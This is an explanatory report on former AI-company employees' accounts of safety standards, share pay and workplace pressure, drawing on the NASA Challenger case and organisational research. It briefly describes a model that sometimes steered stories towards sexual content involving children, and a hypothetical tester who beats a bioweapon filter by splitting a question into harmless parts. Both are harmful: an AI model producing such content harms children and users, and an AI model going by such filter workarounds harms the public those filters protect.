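# What former employees of leading AI companies say about safety standards and pressure at work

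## The companies, their safety promises and the people who work on them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, do research and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. Some of the companies say that such systems could do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for handling the most serious dangers, covers harms including threats to human existence.

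Outsiders see the finished product and whatever documents a company chooses to publish. Mostly only current and former employees know how long the testing took, what it found and who argued against the launch. Since the early 2020s, a growing number of them have talked about it in resignation letters, essays, interviews and court. They disagree about whether the companies are careful enough, and often about how careful the companies should be.

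### Who works on safety, and who decides

Only part of the staff works on safety. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers intend. Evaluators test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, and try to get round its safeguards. Policy staff deal with governments and help draft the company's rules. Others write the safety reports. These include the system card, which accompanies a new model and lists its test results, and the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months on all its public models.

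A former employee's job limits what they can testify to. An evaluator knows how long the tests ran but may never learn why an executive went ahead anyway. A policy researcher may hear the argument over the launch date but be unable to check the test results. Some warnings come from outside the safety teams. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on how to train models. Teams also change, and not always publicly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment group in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

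None of these people decides on a release alone. At OpenAI, test results and a description of the safeguards go to a Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said this committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

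At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

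The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, states that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder questions. Other employees receive a special share that gives them a vote on only a few matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff have a little formal power over the company as well as any influence their advice has.

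A model can do damage before it is released to customers, so the decision to release it is no longer the only one that matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and release. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run, according to a Chinese news report on the proposal, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

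In November 2026, OpenAI also began letting assessors from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The assessors see some of what employees see, but their careers don't depend on OpenAI.

### Safety frameworks and iterative deployment

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually names a threshold, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches it. The strictest versions add a promise to stop until the safeguards exist. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, contained such a pledge, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance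 research institute.

OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind on 1 September 2026, when it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. The company judged that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model at the lower level, "High". At "Critical", it also requires them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

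*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scores cover only what is in the documents, and companies may do more or less than they wrote. The scores were low because, on important matters such as whether to pause development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and did not say clearly who has the final decision. This makes it hard for outsiders and employees to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

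The promises still have some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic did so comprehensively in February 2026, and OpenAI was working on a new version in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

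Companies often use the race argument when they explain how far they will bind themselves. It holds that a careful company should stay at the front because a less careful one would otherwise lead. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its own policy, saying that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for any company that would rather not stop, and insiders disagree sharply about which matters more.

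Companies also rely on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Users find faults that test teams miss, and it is better to find them in a weak model than in a strong one. But the method depends on early failures being small enough to recover from, and Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible. There is also disagreement over who bears the burden of proof. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious handling of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought OpenAI's new account of its approach favoured releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

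### What "safe enough" can mean

A safety standard is the level of care that counts as enough. The phrase can mean what a company promises, what it does, or what an employee personally expects, and much of the public argument about these companies comes from people using it in different senses.

In a hypothetical case, a company's safety framework commits it not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until safeguards have "sufficiently reduced" the risk. The evaluators plan three weeks of tests, but managers cut this to eight days after a rival launches a model. In that time, the filter for dangerous questions blocks 98 of 100 attempts, and a tester gets the other two through by splitting a question into harmless-looking parts. Managers launch the model on schedule with extra monitoring and plan to fix the filter the following month.

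The company promised to reduce the risk sufficiently, and 98 out of 100 may well be sufficient. It ran tests for eight days and launched with a known flaw. The tester expected her colleagues to fix the flaw and repeat the tests before launch. If she tells a reporter that the company cut corners, and a spokesman replies that it followed its framework, both can be right.

Now suppose the next model is given eight days of testing from the start, and the tester no longer minds. Her own standard has fallen to match the company's practice, though the written promise hasn't changed. If the company instead changes "sufficiently reduced" to "monitored", the promise is weaker, but the daily work may not change. And if the tester resigns and her replacement is comfortable with eight days, the team's standard is lower even though nobody has changed their mind.

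### Pay in shares

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Staff usually receive this pay in instalments over several years, so those who leave give up any instalments they haven't yet received.

Anthropic's figures are public because the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that its employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, a typical option was worth about $80 to its holder. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, which comes to about $44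 million each.

The amounts vary widely around that average. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Cameron cites an outside estimate that 600 people have that much and up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, which would leave nearly half the staff below $10 million.

The company's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, Cameron reports, and the shares closed at $97.17, about 17 per cent above the offer price. OpenAI has not yet listed. In September Nolan reported that it was preparing an offering with a target above $1 trillion, and that the date had slipped towards 2027.

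At these valuations, a decision about a launch can affect the savings of the people who advise on it. Anthropic's staff held about 2.9 billion options and awards, so a one-dollar fall in the share price costs them about $2.9 billion, or some $550,000 each on average. A researcher who argues for a three-month delay, or criticises the company in public, may be putting her own wealth and her colleagues' at risk.

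Money can also make it easier to resign, because someone who has sold enough shares can live on the proceeds. Anthropic's employees could sell part of their holdings immediately, under a rule that MOZ's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) calls rare. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of theirs, according to Fore. It helps to know what shares each insider held when they spoke, although owning shares does not prove that their judgement was biased.

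### Three questions, and the ways of speaking out

Time inside a company may change what a researcher regards as safe enough. This could happen through socialisation, in which members of an organisation take on its expectations as their own. It could also happen through the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm, as the tester did with her eight days. But long-serving staff may differ from outsiders simply because of who joins, leaves or answers a survey. This is called a selection effect, and the tester's more relaxed replacement is an example.

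A second question is whether safety culture raises or lowers the standard. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat risk in daily work, whatever the written rules say. A newcomer whose colleagues worry about catastrophe may become more careful, but he may also learn from them that the race against other companies excuses a hurried launch.

Employees who feel pressure can raise a concern inside the company, take it to a regulator, or make it public. Internal complaints rarely come to light unless someone leaks them or a court demands the documents, and reports to regulators are often confidential. The public record therefore over-represents people who chose to go public, many of them after leaving. Some of those who left signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company, so silence is weak evidence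 that a former employee was content.

### Timeline

- December 2020: Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI; he and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic the following year.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first safety framework, and OpenAI follows in December.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable future systems, resign.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter asking for a right to warn about AI risks.
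- February 2026: Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resign in public within days of each other, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports.
- July 2026: More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies sign a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- October 2026: David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, makes his resignation public, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

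## How an organisation can change what its members regard as safe enough

The tester may have stopped minding an eight-day test for several reasons. She may have watched a few launches go well, or picked up the habits of her team. She may have had shares to protect, or assumed that nobody else was worried. She may also have learned that eight days was enough. Social scientists have long studied such changes, but mostly in organisations that don't build AI, such as space agencies and accounting firms.

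### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of its booster rockets, had let hot gas escape. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

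A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken NASA's rules and ignored their engineers to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected the same. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she describes closely studying the three most controversial apparent violations and finding that the managers had followed the rules each time. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. But at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done it.

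Vaughan then reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, drawing on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews. Repeatedly, engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the seal could tolerate that much damage, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When the next shuttle came back safely, the new limit became a precedent, and the engineers started from it when they found more damage. Over the years they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

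This can happen without anyone knowingly taking a gamble. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that found the O-rings acceptable. The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. After damage on one flight, engineers made a repair, and several flights without damage suggested that it had worked. Some damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked normal for the boosters.

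NASA's dependence on launching often and cheaply kept the process going. Both engineers and managers saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their work. One booster manager told Vaughan that faulty parachutes took up far more time than the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". People higher in the organisation also received less information, an effect Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Engineers at the lowest level of the pre-launch review argued for a day over thick packs of charts, while reviewers at the top level got two pages and ten minutes to consider them.

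Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, and only one objected to the interpretation. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because the theory explains why a whole organisation could come to accept a danger better than it explains why some people in it finally refused to.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier AI companies work under similar conditions. Competition pushes them to release quickly, and when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests were good. Anyone who wants more caution then has to prove there is a danger, which is close to what Miles Brundage accused OpenAI of demanding.

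The comparison with NASA is imperfect. NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, while AI companies are still writing theirs, so a practice that people in an older industry would call careless can become the rule. NASA's engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but AI evaluators often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is normal or a warning sign. AI researchers have also thought about this kind of failure much more than NASA's engineers had, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

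They acknowledge having no direct proof of drift. Resignations and loosened safety frameworks could reflect drift, but they could also reflect companies adapting to what they have learned. Investigators usually study an organisation closely only after a disaster, so the famous cases show how drift can happen but not how often it ends harmlessly.

### Learning to be a member

Normalisation lowers a group's standard over time, but a newcomer may meet the lowered standard on the first day. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, described in the 1960s how organisations socialise new members. In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, he calls learning the group's values and behaviour "the price of membership". People learn them from bosses, from slightly more experienced colleagues, and from what earns praise or punishment.

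The process often begins with an experience that shakes the newcomer's confidence. At one engineering company, a supervisor gave each new engineer a circuit that broke several textbook principles and asked for a diagnosis. The engineer usually said it couldn't work. The supervisor then switched it on and explained that the company had been selling it for years. An evaluator who arrives believing that testing should take three weeks, and then sees a model launch without trouble after eight days, gets a similar lesson. The circuit did work, though, so socialisation can pass on real knowledge as well as bad habits.

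Schein also thought that small actions could change beliefs. People who go along with a practice need a reason for having done so, and they can find one in the company's values. Some of the MIT graduates he followed were shocked to find that, once promoted, they had adopted practices they used to condemn in their bosses. One said his ethical standards had changed so gradually over five years that he "hardly noticed it".

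Managers can also cite competition as a reason to accept a risk. One graduate found that an additive might harm consumers even though the regulator had approved it. His boss told him that this was the regulator's problem, and that worrying about such things would raise prices and make it harder to meet the competition. The race argument in AI has the same form, although it also includes a claim about safety.

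Schein's examples come from graduates of a single business school, and he chose the most striking ones. Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, tested the idea more systematically by following 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and comparing their values with their employers'. The auditors who went through the most vigorous socialisation ended up with values closer to their firm's. But recruits who already shared those values adjusted faster, and the best-matched recruits stayed longer, so selection mattered as well. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates who had a more structured induction were more committed to the organisation and made fewer attempts to change how they did the job. None of these studies measured what people regarded as safe.

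An employer can change people's views only so far. Of the graduates Schein followed from the class of 1962, 73 per cent had already left their first job. Newcomers also learn the values of their immediate group much faster than those of the wider organisation, so a strict safety team might raise a newcomer's standard even in a company whose managers want to move faster. The change can also wear off. MIT's courses moved experienced managers towards the faculty's opinions, but most of the shift had reversed within a year of their leaving.

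### Shares and silence

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to examine an unwelcome conclusion more critically than a welcome one. A researcher who would lose money if a launch were delayed might search a bad test result for mistakes but accept a good one without checking. She could do this without lying or even being aware of it.

Something like this may have happened at Silicon Valley Bank, an example in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. The bank's risk department ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, and the run that followed destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues blame the pursuit of short-term profit and a culture that rejected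 bad news. It isn't clear whether the risk staff came to believe the new assumptions, which would be motivated reasoning, or just went along with them.

Shares can also affect judgement indirectly. Schein listed stock options among the ways companies hold on to new staff. An employee who stays for the money may want a better reason for staying, and it is comfortable to believe that the company is careful enough. But shareholders lose money if a model causes a disaster and the public blames the company. Owning shares is therefore likely to weaken an employee's caution most when the harm would fall on outsiders or come after she has sold them.

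A team can also go quiet because its members misjudge one another, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose six testers each think eight days is too short. Each sees five calm colleagues, decides she is unusually anxious, and says nothing. Her silence makes the other five more likely to do the same. The team then behaves as if everyone's standard had changed, though nobody's has. An anonymous poll would quickly reveal the mistake.

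This differs from groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a group puts harmony ahead of dealing with a problem. Members may censor themselves, but groupthink can also occur when everyone knows that others have doubts. According to the magazine Astronomy, it was the leading explanation of the Challenger launch until Vaughan's book appeared in 1996.

The NASA record contains hints of both. The chief engineer for the boosters told Vaughan that the design was not the best, "but still no one was standing up" to call the vehicle unsafe. The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites joined the teleconference, and NASA and Thiokol never brought them all together afterwards to compare their views. Many learned what had happened at the other sites only when they read Vaughan's draft. But only seven of the 15 working engineers on the call opposed the launch, so some of the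 silence at NASA was probably sincere agreement. NASA also lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had not spoken up about years of foam strikes, but they may not have been worried.

### Leaving or speaking out

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once and gives them time to complain.

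*Exit voice loyalty* (Hirschman, 1994) argues that voice, meaning complaints and objections to an organisation, is "fatally weakened" when a firm's most quality-conscious customers, or an organisation's most valuable members, leave. The people who notice a decline first are often the best at complaining about it. If the same is true of safety researchers, each resignation makes the next internal objection easier to ignore.

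The possibility that employees will leave can also give them more influence when they raise concerns, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they would struggle to replace. This bargaining power is greatest before the employee leaves. Kroll and colleagues note that companies compete fiercely for AI developers, and that leading experts move between firms according to how serious they think each one is about safety.

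A public resignation combines exit (leaving) with voice (speaking out). Hirschman observed that the hippies dropped out of society so spectacularly that they came closer to voice than earlier Americans who had simply moved away. When he returned to the theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he added that speaking out is usually a chore but can become deeply fulfilling in itself. So the employees who criticise a company most loudly do not necessarily have the most serious problems to report.

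### A lower average without a change of mind

Departures can also change a company's average standard directly. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers. Fifty think a new model needs eight weeks of testing and 50 think it needs two, so the average is five weeks. If 30 people from the eight-week group and five from the two-week group then leave, the average falls to about 3.8 weeks.

That leaves 20 people who want eight weeks and 45 who want two, for an average of (20 × 8 + 45 × 2) ÷ 65, or about 3.8 weeks. The average among the 35 who left is (30 × 8 + 5 × 2) ÷ 35, or about 7.1 weeks. Nobody has changed their mind, but an outsider who interviewed both groups might conclude that staying at the company had made people less careful.

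The average would also fall from five weeks to 3.8 if nobody left and the cautious half came to think that 5.7 weeks was enough. A survey would have to ask the same people twice to show whether the average fell because people left or because they changed their minds. If it fell only because people left, the 20 cautious researchers who stayed would still say eight weeks.

Recruitment can reverse the fall or deepen it. If the company hires 35 replacements who all want eight weeks, the average rises to 5.3, higher than before anyone left. If they all want two weeks, it drops to 3.2. The textbook chapter *Social Dynamics of Organizations* summarises a model, proposed by Schneider in 1987, in which organisations tend to attract people who resemble their founders and senior leaders, choose those who fit, and lose those who don't. At a company whose founders fear catastrophe, this could keep bringing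 in worried people, but it could also bring in people who share the founders' confidence that they are the right ones to build the technology.

### Learning, and the habits of safer organisations

A researcher may also change her standard for a good reason. She might join wanting eight weeks of testing, then learn from the records that the last five weeks have never revealed a problem, and accept a shorter period. Or she might learn that safeguards fail more often than the public reports suggest, and want twelve weeks.

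But NASA's engineers thought they were learning too. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at when standards change, which can partly distinguish learning from drift. Rules should change after new safety findings if a company is learning, and loosen after competitors' moves if it is drifting. By this test, cutting three weeks to eight days because a rival has launched a model looks like drift. The test can mislead, because a company in a hurry might find sound reasons to go faster that it would not otherwise have looked for.

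Researchers have also studied high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their staff treat small irregularities as information about the whole system. They check one another's work, rehearse failures, and investigate mistakes without looking first for someone to blame. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which she presents as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right (Vaughan, 2024). But controllers handle similar flights every day, while each new AI model may have abilities that nobody has tested before. Anyone who compares AI companies with airports and nuclear plants, as David Robinson did after leaving OpenAI, has to allow for this difference.

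Kroll and colleagues give an example from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", a limit on failures that managers accept in advance. Once a service has used up its budget, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they must explain why in a written review. The rule is easier to keep because downtime costs the company money. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests in both the short and the long term, Kroll and colleagues think pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

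They also warn against treating culture as something managers can install. A company might appoint a devil's advocate, for example, but experiments have found that this has little effect if the dissent isn't genuine or colleagues regard it as a formality. Permission to object isn't enough either, as Thiokol's engineers found. The organisation needs to have decided beforehand that certain objections will stop the work, even if stopping sets the organisation back.

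NASA's reforms after Challenger support the warning. The presidential commission told the agency to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that it lacked that authority, and that the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Seventeen years after Challenger, the agency lost Columbia in much the same way. The Columbia investigators expected NASA to resist their recommendations too.

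Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI itself could be the disaster and prefer to study how systems fail in use. Many safety researchers at frontier AI companies would disagree, but the organisational lessons don't depend on who is right.

### What each mechanism predicts

Almost all of this evidence comes from other industries. Vaughan studied NASA, Schein followed business graduates, Chatman followed auditors, and Hirschman wrote about customers and members of organisations in general. Barkett and colleagues and Kroll and colleagues apply such findings to AI, but neither group measured how AI employees' standards change. The evidence here for motivated reasoning and pluralistic ignorance is weaker still, since the bank and NASA cases only illustrate them. Interviewers have asked AI company staff about culture and pressure, but a single interview can't show whether someone's standard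 has changed. Selective departures would change the average standard among remaining staff in any industry, but this doesn't tell us who actually leaves.

The table gives what each mechanism would lead one to expect at a frontier AI company.

| Mechanism | Newcomers | People who stay | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Notice shortcuts that colleagues no longer see | Accept a little more risk after each uneventful launch | Recognise the drift only in hindsight |
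| Socialisation | Move towards their own team's standard, whether stricter or looser | Change again after a promotion or transfer | Leave early because they don't fit, or drift back to their old views afterwards |
| Motivated reasoning | Grow less cautious as their shares gain value | Are least cautious when a delay would cost them most | Become more critical once they have sold |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Stop raising doubts when colleagues seem calm | Sound more worried in anonymous surveys than in meetings | Are surprised to learn how many agreed with them |
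| Exit and voice | Speak up more if they could easily find another job | Object less once the strongest critics have gone | Often complained inside the company first |
| Selection | Resemble the people already there | Hold the views they arrived with | Also hold the views they arrived with, but are stricter on average |
| Better knowledge | Revise their standard up or down as they see test results | Can name the finding that changed their mind | Keep the revised standard |
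| Recruitment of worried people | Are stricter than existing staff | Keep their own views while the company's average rises | Leave if the company disappoints them |
| High-reliability habits | Learn to report small problems | Can point to launches that an objection delayed | Seldom give ignored warnings as their reason |

Some of these predictions overlap, so the most useful evidence comes from following the same person for years. If a researcher's standards loosened at work and tightened again within a year of leaving, that would suggest socialisation. If they tightened only after she sold her shares, money would be the more likely cause. If she still thought eight days was enough after leaving and selling all her shares, her view may well have come from something she learned.

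## Accounts by people who left OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees have published many facts and judgements about the company since 2024, but they have seldom described their own standards changing. If the tester with the eight-day schedule resigned, her farewell letter might include all three. She might write that managers gave her eight days, a fact she witnessed and an old email could confirm. She might add that nobody at the company takes safety seriously any more, a judgement of the culture that a colleague might dispute. Only an admission that she used to insist on three weeks but had come to accept less would describe a change in her own standard.

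### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. In posts on X on 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place in the world to do this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time and they had finally reached a breaking point. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the preceding months, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured at the time of the promise. He also complained that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

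The shortage of computing power is the most specific claim in Leike's statement, and he saw it himself. His remark about shiny products is a judgement, but as an executive he had a wider view than most researchers. By his account, OpenAI's practice slipped while his own standard stayed the same. But any manager who loses a long argument over resources is likely to think the company has its priorities wrong, and his posts alone are not enough to show whether OpenAI did.

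Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. A day later, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI had been laying the foundations for safe deployment. They added that nobody had a proven playbook for the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

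Sutskever, the team's other leader, resigned in the same week but gave the opposite public assessment, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged criticism, which makes praise from departing employees harder to interpret.

More researchers then left, and Fortune named eight of them, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told the magazine that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. Losing nearly half of such a group could greatly change its average standard. But the researchers did not necessarily all leave in protest. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

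### Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo

Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he had worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other departments.

Brundage explained his departure in an essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which is much friendlier than Leike's posts. He wrote that he had done much of what he came to do and wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry. He also found it hard to publish on every subject he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent that people reviewed its research from many angles. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready for AGI, and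 that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he treated whether they would be ready in time as a separate question.

OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to leave and was grateful for his work. It had little to rebut, since he had criticised every company, not only OpenAI.

In 2019 Brundage spoke reassuringly about OpenAI's culture. By 2024 he was warning colleagues that the company would make bad decisions if they gave in to groupthink, and urging those who stayed to keep raising concerns. He thought culture mattered especially at frontier AI companies because regulation decided so little of what they did. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI grew from a lab of roughly a hundred people in 2019 to a company of well over a thousand in 2024, and a culture he had once trusted may have needed more protection. He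 may also have become more worried, but without a record of what he would have accepted at each date, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from a change in him rather than in OpenAI.

Brundage said he wanted to become more independent, because it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while belonging to it. This is consistent with both socialisation and motivated reasoning, but he didn't name an opinion that his job had distorted. Five months later he publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, which was much sharper than anything in his farewell essay. He may have changed his mind after leaving or felt freer to say what he already thought.

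Richard Ngo, who worked on forecasting and governance under Brundage, resigned a few weeks after him. Ngo told colleagues that he had no single main reason for leaving. He still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months at OpenAI, which made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long run. He also wanted to do research more publicly and with more people. In that message he described losing trust in the company, but did not say whether he had become stricter or more lenient about risk. He has separately discussed how institutional pressure distorts thinking. If he is right, employees may find it hard to notice changes in their own standards as they happen.

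### Steven Adler

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities, and left in November 2024. He announced his departure on X on 27 January 2025, writing that the pace of AI development terrified him and that he wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to retire. He wrote that no company had solved alignment, and that the faster companies raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time.

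Adler blamed competition more than OpenAI. He argued that even a company that wanted to be careful would have to speed up, because others could catch up by cutting corners. He concluded that governments needed to set rules for the whole industry, and he asked the companies to be candid about which rules would work. Fortune (2025) noted a similar complaint from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who compared the competition to a race towards the edge of a cliff, run by chief executives who themselves said that the winner might well cause human extinction.

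American technology shares fell on the day Adler posted, after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, appeared to have matched or beaten leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

Adler's later statements include more details that outsiders could check. In an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, he described leading OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, when the team discovered that a text adventure game built on the company's models was producing a lot of sexual content, some of it involving children. Users started many of these stories, but the model sometimes steered towards them itself. After months of discussion, the company banned erotic uses. In 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, saying it had mitigated the serious mental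 health problems connected with its chatbot. Adler asked the company to publish evidence of this.

Adler saw the 2021 problem and the ban firsthand. But he left almost a year before Altman's announcement, so he couldn't know from experience whether the new safeguards worked. That is partly why his request for evidence is reasonable.

In a later interview, Adler recalled a safety meeting at which a speaker described OpenAI as "not just a business". The speaker may have been reminding people of the company's mission. The phrase could also suggest that people in the room had begun to think of OpenAI as a business first, since someone at a small research lab would hardly have needed to say it. Both readings concern the company's culture rather than Adler himself. He said that he was frightened by the pace "these days", which implies that his fear had grown, but he didn't say that OpenAI had changed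 how much risk he was willing to accept.

### Zoë Hitzig and objections to the business

In a single week in February 2026, at least four senior people publicly announced that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She announced her resignation in The New York Times as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

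Hitzig worried that advertising based on what users had told ChatGPT could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Users had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, creating an "archive of human candor", as Tech Brew quotes her. Many had confided in it because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She didn't object to advertising in itself, since running AI is expensive and somebody has to pay for it.

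OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but she argued that OpenAI would have a strong incentive to override them once it depended on the revenue. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and then weakened those promises as its advertising business grew. OpenAI could keep its promise for years without disproving her prediction.

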